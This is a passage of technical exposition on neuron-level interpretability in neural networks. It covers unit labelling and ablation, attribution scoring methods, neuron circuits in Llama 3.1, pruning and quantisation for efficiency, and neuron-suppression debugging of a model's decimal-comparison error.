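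Bau, Zhu and colleagues combined labels with ablation in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Their classifier, VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and they ran the ablation experiments on the 512 units, or channels, in its last convolutional layer.

To label a unit, the researchers marked the parts of the pictures where its activation was in its top 1% across all the pictures. A separate network marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared. For every unit and concept, the researchers divided the area where the two marks overlapped by the total area they covered. They labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest ratio, and left units below 4% out of the summary of what the layer detects. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with a ratio of 9.0%, though "airplane" was not one of the 365 training categories.

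Such ratios look low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticised the 2017 version of the method for them. They are low partly because a unit's marks always cover 1% of the total area, so a concept that covers 10% of it can't score above 10% even if every mark lies on the concept. A simple threshold on unit 150 gives better evidence that the airplane label meant something. It separated airplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The 2023 critique also objected that overlap doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the unit, but the 2020 study did remove units.

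Bau and colleagues set units to zero without retraining and measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by how much damage each one did on training pictures, then tested groups of them on separate pictures. For "ski resort", the results were:

| Units removed from the last layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
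|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for recognising ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Recognising other scenes also depended mainly on a small share of the units. Averaged over all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

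This is good evidence that a few units carry most of the information about a given scene. It's weaker evidence that the labels can be used to predict what removing a unit will do, because the team picked the units by how much damage removing them caused and looked at the labels afterwards. Removing twenty "tree" units from the network that generates pictures of churches is the better test, because the team chose those units by how well they matched "tree" before removing them. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same and the parts that trees had hidden appeared.

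A network may be able to generate an object without the unit labelled for it, even when the label is accurate. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, the activation of unit 314 predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the network often generated windows while the unit was inactive, so other units can evidently produce them too.

### Attribution scores

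Removing units one at a time is practical in a layer of 512 units, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. A neuron may also matter at one token and not at the next, so researchers usually count each neuron at each position as a separate unit. Testing all of them on a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs of the model, and 300 such prompts would take 1.4 billion. An attribution score estimates each unit's effect without these runs.

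The simplest estimate uses the gradient, which gives the slope of $m$ with respect to each activation. One backward pass through the network computes these slopes for all neurons at once. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ the comparison prompt, attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect as

$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

with the slope taken at the original activation. This works if the slope stays about the same between the two activations, which it often doesn't. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with the neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt, the real effect is 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0.

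Integrated gradients instead average the slope over the whole path between the two activations:

$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(x;\ v \leftarrow v_\alpha)}{\partial v}\, d\alpha, \qquad v_\alpha = v(x') + \alpha\,\Delta v$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points. With ten evenly spaced points, the slope is 1 at three of them, so the estimate is 3 × 3/10 = 0.9. More points give a better estimate but need more backward passes. When researchers change one neuron on its own, the exact integral always equals the patching effect. But to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons in ten backward passes, they have to change many neurons together, and then a neuron's integral may not equal its patching effect.

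Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed a method that needs only one backward pass. RelP, short for relevance patching, uses the formula of attribution patching but takes the slope in a simplified copy of the model:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}$$

The simplified copy gives the same output on this prompt, but the gradient calculation treats some quantities as constants. These include the factor that normalisation divides by and the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. Llama's activation function multiplies its input $z$ by a number $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP also treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant.

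In the example with the flat stretch, the same treatment fixes the ratio of output to input at 1/3, its value at an activation of 3. Using this ratio as the slope gives an estimate of 3 × 1/3 = 1. RelP gets the correct answer here with a single slope, but only because the comparison activation was 0. If it had been 1, the real effect would be zero, since $m$ is flat from 1 to 3, but RelP would estimate 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67. RelP is therefore an approximation that researchers have to check against real interventions.

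A gated MLP block needs one more correction because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

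Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The researchers summed the scores over the coordinates of each output, so the test doesn't show how accurate RelP is for a single neuron.

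### Faithfulness and completeness

Once every neuron has a score, researchers keep the $k$ highest-scoring ones as a candidate circuit. They then ablate neurons for real to see whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour. Let $m(C)$ be the measurement when only the neurons in circuit $C$ keep their normal activations, $m(\bar C)$ the measurement when only the neurons outside it do, $m(M)$ that of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measurement with every neuron ablated. Then

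$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour without the other neurons. It has a completeness of 0, because the other neurons can't produce any of the behaviour without it. (The name is confusing, since a lower completeness is better.)

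In the ski resort example, setting all 512 units to zero makes the network give the same answer for every picture, so its accuracy is 50%. Keeping only the 20 most important units gives a faithfulness of (77.7 − 50)/(81.4 − 50) ≈ 0.88. Removing those 20 instead gives a completeness of (53.5 − 50)/(81.4 − 50) ≈ 0.11.

Both scores depend on the type of ablation, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, sets neuron activations to zero, while the main experiments below replace them with their averages.

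### Circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues used these tools to ask whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour in a modern language model. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B, before chat training. They used four tasks, each built from a template:

| Prompt and correct verb | Comparison prompt and verb |
|---|---|
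| The parents → are | The parent → is |
| The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

For each task, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 held-out pairs. The measurement $m$ was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect form.

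Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoder features. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 learned features accounted for most of the behaviour on similar tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons were wrong to treat the coordinates of the MLP block's output as neurons. The output projection has already mixed the neurons together by that point, so Olah's reason for expecting meaningful axes didn't apply.

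With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits made of neurons before the projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates after it. The neurons' attribution scores also had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total. The same pattern appeared in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

With integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Switching to RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons, out of about 2.3 million combinations of neuron and position in a five-token prompt, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison also somewhat favoured the autoencoders. They don't reproduce the original activations exactly, but Arora and colleagues allowed the leftover error into a circuit whenever its score was high enough.

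Many of the neurons had roles that made sense for the task. In prompts like the one about secretaries, neurons in the middle layers responded to whether the noun was singular or plural, and neurons in the last few layers affected the form of the verb. The researchers who read the top examples for neuron 4140 in layer 17 concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages. Its automatic description in the Transluce set begins "words indicating qualities or categories", which probably wouldn't have helped anyone guess why the neuron was in the circuit.

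The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The tests counted only MLP neurons as units and left every attention head working, so the circuit leaves out whatever attention contributes. The other neurons kept their average activations over the templated sentences. As with the neuron that registers English, this preserves anything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural in these sentences, but not for everything the model needs to continue them. Whether another set of neurons would have done equally well is a separate question.

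RelP also fixes the attention weights, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on which words later layers attend to. Its scores might therefore rank some neurons too low. The final tests run on the original model, so they would reveal a circuit that failed because those neurons were missing, but they wouldn't correct the scores. RelP also isn't always more accurate than an ordinary gradient method. On a public benchmark of circuits made from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, both had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1.

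Most behaviours don't come with matched pairs of prompts, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without the comparison prompts. They used zero as the comparison activation, which made a neuron's score its activation times the gradient. Neurons before the projection again gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units, and circuits found with RelP again contained fewer neurons than those found with integrated gradients. Both results held whether the tests used mean or zero ablation. But the experiment still used templated sentences, and the tests still compared the two verb forms from each pair, so it is unclear how well the method would work on ordinary text.

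Finding the neurons is also easier than finding how they connect. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the connections between them and kept the strongest. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram. They acknowledge that even the list of neurons in a reasonably full circuit is too long for a person to interpret easily.

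### From Dallas to Austin

Their second main case needed two steps of reasoning. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could answer this by going from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had found features for these steps in a different model, using a type of transcoder that spans several layers. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they could also find the steps in plain neurons.

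For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The team chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. These groups matched those from the earlier study, but the labels were sometimes loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words ending in "un". The team had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task and at many positions. As with zero ablation, using zero as the comparison value can give a high score to a neuron that is always strongly active, even if it carries no information about the question.

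They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, when the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, even though its neurons had high attribution scores. The team picked one multiplier per group to display, and multiplying by −4 may produce activations the neurons never normally have. The result shows that the groups can change the answer, but is weaker evidence of how much each one contributes in a normal run.

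The team also tested one neuron on all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by a narrower range of values, from 0 to 2. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Changing its activation within this range switched the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions, such as from Austin to Texas. This fits the idea that the model works out the state first and that this neuron then helps it get from the state to the capital.

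The same approach worked on arithmetic. The team gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each digit, they compared pairs of sums, one with an answer ending in that digit and one without, and measured how often a neuron's score was higher for the first. A neuron unrelated to the digit would be at 50%. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron at 90% or above, or at 10% or below, which is just as informative. Earlier work had found neurons that respond to the last digit, and the attribution scores add evidence that these neurons contribute to the model's answer.

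## Using neuron measurements to make models smaller and faster

Engineers can make a model smaller or faster by deleting neurons (pruning), storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation), or skipping the neurons that a particular input doesn't need (conditional computation). The main methods use a statistic, such as the size of an activation, to choose which parts of the network to remove, store less precisely or skip, so engineers don't need to know what any neuron responds to.

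### What removing a neuron saves

A neuron's gate row, up row and output column each contain one parameter for every number in the residual stream. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8B model has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons per layer. Each neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 parameters. All 458,752 neurons together have about 5.64 billion parameters, or 70% of the 8.03 billion that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for Llama 3.1 8B.

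Removing 10% of the neurons cuts about 564 million parameters, or 7.0% of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model shrinks from 16.1 to 14.9 gigabytes. To halve the model by removing neurons alone, an engineer would have to delete 71% of them.

All three of a neuron's vectors must be removed together. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) explains that the gate and up matrices must keep the same dimensions because the block multiplies their outputs coordinate by coordinate. Graphics processors work best with certain matrix sizes, so engineers may keep the number of remaining neurons divisible by 128. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means removing 1,408 neurons per layer instead of 1,434.

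### Choosing what to prune

The oldest method deletes the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, showed why this works badly in language models. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 0.1 and 0.5. If the first input is typically around 100 and the second around 1, the smaller weight contributes about 10 to the total and the larger one only 0.5. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input:

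$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here the weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over a sample of text. Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights for each output to zero. The sample was only 128 sequences of web text, and the method needs no further training.

Removing half the weights with Wanda reduced LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2%. Removing the smallest weights instead reduced it to 46.9%. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, lost only 0.3 percentage points with Wanda.

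But Wanda removes scattered weights, not neurons, and a matrix full of scattered zeros still takes about as much memory and time on ordinary hardware. Deleting whole neurons makes the matrices smaller. The same reasoning gives a score for a neuron. Zeroing neuron $i$ changes the block's output at token $t$ by $h_i(t)\,d_i$, so the total size of the change over the sample is

$$s_i = \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \, \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t h_i(t)^2}$$

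Squaring the Wanda scores of the weights in the neuron's output column, adding them up and taking the square root gives the same number. Like Wanda, this score does not account for how later layers use the neuron's contribution.

Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, use an even simpler score, the sum of squared activations without the output vector. Their method, Putri, runs web text through the model and works through the MLP blocks in order. In each block it deletes the lowest-scoring neurons, then adjusts the output vectors of the remaining ones so that the block's output stays as close as possible to the original. If $H$ holds the original activations, with one row per token, and $H_P$ only those of the neurons that remain, the new output weights are

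$$\hat W = \arg\min_{W'} \lVert H W_{\text{down}}^{\top} - H_P W' \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose neuron A's activation is always exactly twice neuron B's. Putri can delete B and add half of B's output vector to A's without changing the block's output. Zeroing B without this adjustment might make the model much worse, so a large effect in an ablation doesn't prove that an engineer has to keep the neuron. After pruning the MLP blocks, Putri removes attention heads, choosing those whose removal least harms the model's predictions.

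### How well pruning works now

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. In Qwen3-4B, removing a quarter of the parameters raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.8 to 15.8, and removing half raised it to 41.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing half raised it from 6.4 to 39.3. Removing half the parameters of the larger Qwen3-14B lowered its score from 77.3% to 23.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%.

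These losses look much worse than Wanda's at the same 50%, probably in part because removing a whole neuron also removes its useful weights. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues say that engineers don't use pruning because it can't shrink models enough, and that it would have to remove at least 90% of the parameters to be useful. That standard seems too strict, since removing 10% would be enough for someone whose model is slightly too big for a device. But at 90% the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B was 644, so pruning is far from meeting it.

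Smaller cuts can work on a model with a narrow job. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from Qwen models trained for mathematics and programming. They ranked the neurons by how much more active each one was on the target task than on general questions and everyday dialogue, and deleted those at the bottom. The results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model were:

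| Neurons removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after more training | Memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | – | 14.3 GB | 35.8 |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 13.2 GB | 38.5 |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 12.2 GB | 39.9 |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 10.6 GB | 42.7 |

Removing 35% of the model's neurons made it only 19% faster. With 30% removed, nearly every run ended in endless repetition. Accuracy scores don't fully reflect this damage, because the model had often given the right answer before it began repeating, and those runs still counted as correct. More training reduced the repetition to about 23% of runs. The small programming model was much more easily damaged. Removing about 5% of its neurons cut its score from 62.8% to 47.6%.

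### Storing numbers at lower precision

Quantisation keeps every neuron but stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits. A common 8-bit method divides the range of a group of numbers into equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right), \qquad \hat x = \frac{q \,\max|x|}{127}$$

For the numbers 0.3, 0.9 and −0.6, the step is 0.9/127, or about 0.007, so the rounding errors are tiny. If the same group also contains a 100, the step grows to 0.79 and the other numbers lose most of their precision. The 0.3 becomes 0, the 0.9 becomes 0.79 and the −0.6 becomes −0.79.

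Large language models do have such values. Sun and colleagues describe a 2022 finding by Tim Dettmers and co-workers that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few coordinates take values about 100 times larger than typical ones. Setting these few to zero seriously harms the model's predictions, so engineers can't simply throw them away. LLM.int8(), the method that came out of that work, separates them from the rest. If $O$ is the set of extreme coordinates and $W_j$ is the column of weights that multiplies $x_j$,

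$$Wx = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in O} W_j x_j}_{\text{16 bits}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin O} W_j x_j}_{\text{8 bits}}$$

Researchers later found "super weights", single weights whose removal can ruin a language model's output. Engineers can identify both these weights and the extreme coordinates that need protecting by their size or by the damage that removing them does. The extreme coordinates are in the vectors that pass between blocks, so they aren't neurons in the sense used here. They are also surprising on Olah's account, because we wouldn't expect extreme values to collect in a few fixed coordinates if the residual stream had no preferred axes in practice.

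Storing Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and about 4 at 4 bits, ignoring the small amount of space needed for the scales. Pruning the 16-bit model to 8 gigabytes would mean removing half its parameters. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many of the notable advances in reducing the resources language models need had come from quantisation. In 2026, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues still hoped that future pruning methods would bring gains comparable to those from quantisation. They also point out that quantisation is limited by the number of bits available to remove, while pruning has no such limit in theory.

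### Computing only the neurons an input needs

A neuron that does nothing for one token may be essential for the next, so conditional computation keeps all the neurons but computes only some of them for each token. This saves time but usually not storage, because every weight still has to be stored.

Checking whether a neuron's activation is small takes most of the computation that skipping the neuron would save. A system can instead compute all the gate rows first and skip the neurons whose gates are nearly closed. The gate rows are a third of the block's work, so skipping half the neurons this way leaves 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of it. To save half the work, the system has to choose which neurons to skip before it computes any of them.

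Deja Vu, an early system from 2023, used small trained networks to predict which neurons each input would need. Some neurons are active on many inputs while most are rarely active, so PowerInfer kept the frequently active ones on the graphics processor and ran the others on the computer's main processor.

*WIDE* (2026) trains a router, a small network that chooses which groups of neurons and attention heads to use for each token. On Llama 3 models, it outperformed the best method that removes the same neurons for every token by up to 18.7%. With half of Llama 3.1 8B switched off, enlarging the groups to 512 neurons reduced accuracy by 9 points. Hardware handles large groups more easily, but the router then has to keep some neurons that aren't useful for the token or drop some that are.

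Skipping neurons is harder when a model serves many users at once. If each of 32 requests needs a different random 10% of the neurons, together they need $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%, so almost none can be skipped. Real requests overlap more than that, but the problem remains. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) therefore scores the neurons for the whole batch of requests, picks one set for all of them, and updates it periodically as the model writes. It uses only activations and needs no training.

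### Whether the meaning of a neuron helps

Meaning could still be useful if the neurons people can understand were also the ones doing most of the work. An engineer could then protect those and delete the confusing ones. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested a version of this idea in three image classifiers. For each unit, the DeepMind researchers behind it computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

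where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then deleted units one at a time and measured how much the classifier's error grew.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units was no more harmful than deleting others. Selectivity also had no positive relationship with the total size of a unit's weights, which engineers had already used successfully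 for pruning.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) summarised the result as showing that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. This is discouraging for pruning, but the summary goes slightly further than the experiment, because class selectivity and interpretability are different. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied respond to curves in cats, cars and cups alike, so they may well have low class selectivity, yet they are among the best-understood neurons. The original paper acknowledges that it didn't test selectivity for features.

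Looking only at total error also hides damage to single classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a follow-up that looked at the class each deletion hurt most. Deleting more selective units tended to cause larger drops in that class, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some selective units were critical for a class, and many were unimportant. This fits the ski resort experiment, where the damage was mostly to one kind of scene.

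Deleting units one at a time can also miss the importance of units that back each other up, as some attention heads do. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that when other researchers deleted many units together, selectivity looked mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided deletion altogether. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or punished selectivity:

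$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the network towards less selective units, and a positive one towards more selective units. On Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. The network could match its original accuracy with a third of its original selectivity. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy with almost no selectivity left. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested, and on Tiny ImageNet the strongest push lowered it to about 25%.

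The selectivity could have moved from single units to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most class-selective combinations. Selectivity fell there too, although it hardly changed in the last two layers. Facebook AI's summary of the work, *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), also reports that the less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately altered pictures.

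It's unclear how far this carries over to language models, but probably not very far. Leavitt and Morcos limit their findings to convolutional networks that classify images, and say that even there the benchmark images might be unusual. Language models don't sort their input into ten or a few hundred classes. For example, the plural-noun neuron that Arora and colleagues found in Llama has a clear role in choosing a verb, but no obvious class to be selective for. In language models too, a tidy response pattern should be no evidence that a neuron is important, so researchers still have to measure its effect.

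### Selecting neurons by task

Siam and colleagues come closer to a test of meaning in language models. They gave neuron $n$ the score

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_n}$$

where the averages are of the size of its activation on the target task and on the other prompts, and $\sigma_n$ is its standard deviation over all of them. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons consistently did less harm than removing random ones. Removing the highest-scoring 10% destroyed the model's ability to do the target task, while its answers to general questions and dialogue changed relatively little. Here, unlike in the image classifiers, selectivity for a task did predict importance for that task.

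This doesn't show that choosing neurons by their meaning works better than using a simpler statistic. A neuron that is much more active on mathematics than elsewhere is often also one of the most active on mathematics, so a score like Wanda's would probably keep it too. Siam and colleagues compared their ranking with removing neurons at random and in reverse order, but not with such a score. They also point out a flaw in their ranking. A neuron that averages 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 elsewhere can get the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, although the first may well contribute more to the task and would score higher on activation alone.

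A fair comparison would rank the same neurons once by their descriptions and once by a statistic, remove the same number from each ranking, and test both models on the same tasks. Siam and colleagues chose prompts that represented mathematics and selected neurons by their activations, without using descriptions.

*ConceptPrune* (2024) works in a similar way on image generators. It computes Wanda scores on prompts that contain an unwanted concept, then removes the weights that score highest. The goal is to remove a concept, but the person who chooses the prompts defines what that concept is.

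Understanding neurons might also help with pruning because the choice of sample text affects which neurons look important. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 100,000 and 0 on the rest, while another has an activation of 0.1 on every token. Over 100,000 tokens, their sums of squares are 100 and 1,000, so if their output vectors are equally long, the second neuron looks more important. Yet its contribution never changes, so an engineer could replace it with a constant without changing the model's output. The first might be needed for a rare language or for recognising a dangerous request. With a good description of that neuron, the engineer would know about this risk before deleting it. The engineer could also add such text to the sample, but only after realising that it was missing.

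### Using measurements during training

Leavitt and Morcos's penalty already used neuron measurements to guide training, and on Tiny ImageNet it improved the network by making its units *less* class-selective. Deletion experiments can guide training too. In their 2018 experiments, DeepMind researchers found that networks that had memorised their training examples depended more on individual units than networks that had learned general patterns. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different settings and measured how well each kept its accuracy as more units were removed. This robustness had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. When the researchers used it to choose among 48 settings at a time, they picked one of the best five 83% of the time. An engineer could therefore compare training settings without setting aside test data or describing any unit. The researchers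 tried this only on small networks and simple data.

Goodfire wants to use meaning itself. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company proposes to inspect what a model would learn from each training example and let developers choose which parts to keep. It gives the example of a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach the model both mathematics and pirate talk. Goodfire's simple demonstration uses features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, and scores feature $k$ as

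$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_k(t)\,\big(f_k \cdot \nabla_t\big)$$

where $a_k(t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$, $f_k$ its direction in the residual stream, and $\nabla_t$ the gradient there. Features with large scores show which concepts the training step is likely to affect. A developer could then try to block the pirate features and keep the mathematical ones.

Goodfire says that just removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. The company says it has algorithms that avoid this, but its essay doesn't describe them in detail. Its main practical claim is that it reduced hallucinations by using a probe (a small detector that reads activations) to reward the model during training for avoiding them. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't earn the reward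 by changing the activations that the probe reads. Goodfire says the reduction held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. These are a developer's claims about its own method, and the essay gives no figures for the reduction.

Goodfire acknowledges that its methods can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's parts may drift during training, which would make old labels wrong. Training a model with an interpretability tool may also make that tool less reliable as a safety check afterwards. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing, but calls this solution hypothetical. It adds that tools which share assumptions about how models represent things could miss the same problems.

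## Tracing errors to neurons and repairing them

To debug a wrong answer, an engineer looks for the neurons that contributed to it, whereas pruning scores rank neurons over a whole sample of text. The engineer chooses a measurement, such as the logit of the wrong answer minus the logit of the right one, computes an attribution score for each neuron, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. There may be hundreds of these with overlapping descriptions, so a language model sorts them into groups such as "dates" or "legal terms". The engineer then sets one group's activations to zero and runs the prompt again.

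If the answer is now right, researchers should check that suppressing a random group of the same number of neurons doesn't also correct it, because a model that was almost undecided may change its answer after any small disturbance. They should also check that the model still does as well as before on unrelated questions, including some for which it needs the suppressed neurons.

### The model that thought 9.11 was larger than 9.8

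The best-known example comes from Transluce, which built an interface for this procedure in 2024 using the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct output 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The neurons with high attribution scores included groups described as responding to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. After Transluce suppressed these groups, the model output 9.8.

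The descriptions suggest a reason for the mistake. As dates, 9/11 comes after 9/8, and in the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. A model that read the numbers either way would put 9.11 later and might therefore call it larger. This explanation would be hard to guess from the wrong answer alone, and it suggests further tests, such as whether the model makes the same mistake with 3.8 and 3.11, which don't recall a famous date.

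However, the demonstration repaired the answer to only one question, and the descriptions may not fit what the neurons were doing on that question. Choi and colleagues warn that neurons with high attribution scores sometimes have activations below the range their descriptions cover. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to Bible verses might respond more weakly to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark. Suppressing it could still correct the answer, but it would be wrong to explain the error as an association with the Bible.

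A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* described using the same interface on a different mistake. Llama had said there were no Rs in "berry". The reader found and suppressed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, which were presumably active because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. The model then correctly answered that there were two. This is only an anecdote, and people are more likely to post about repairs that worked.

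Trying several groups also makes a lucky repair more likely. Suppose suppressing an irrelevant group corrects a nearly tied answer one time in five. Someone who tries five such groups has a $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ chance of finding at least one that corrects the answer, if the attempts are independent. That group will have a description, and people can usually think of a story that connects the description to the question.

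Other researchers explain the decimal mistake without referring to the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the way models split text into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens will judge 9.11 to be larger because 11 is larger than 9. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit separately instead of the number's value, which could also cause comparison mistakes. Neither explanation rules out Transluce's. If the model has no good representation of the value, other associations of "9" followed by "11" may have more influence on the answer.

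Some evidence suggests that a model can represent the correct comparison without using it in its answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on pairs of numbers written in different notations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the larger number 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, while a linear probe on its internal activations was right 95% of the time. Suppressing an interfering group of neurons could correct this kind of mistake, but the error with 9.8 and 9.11 may not work the same way.

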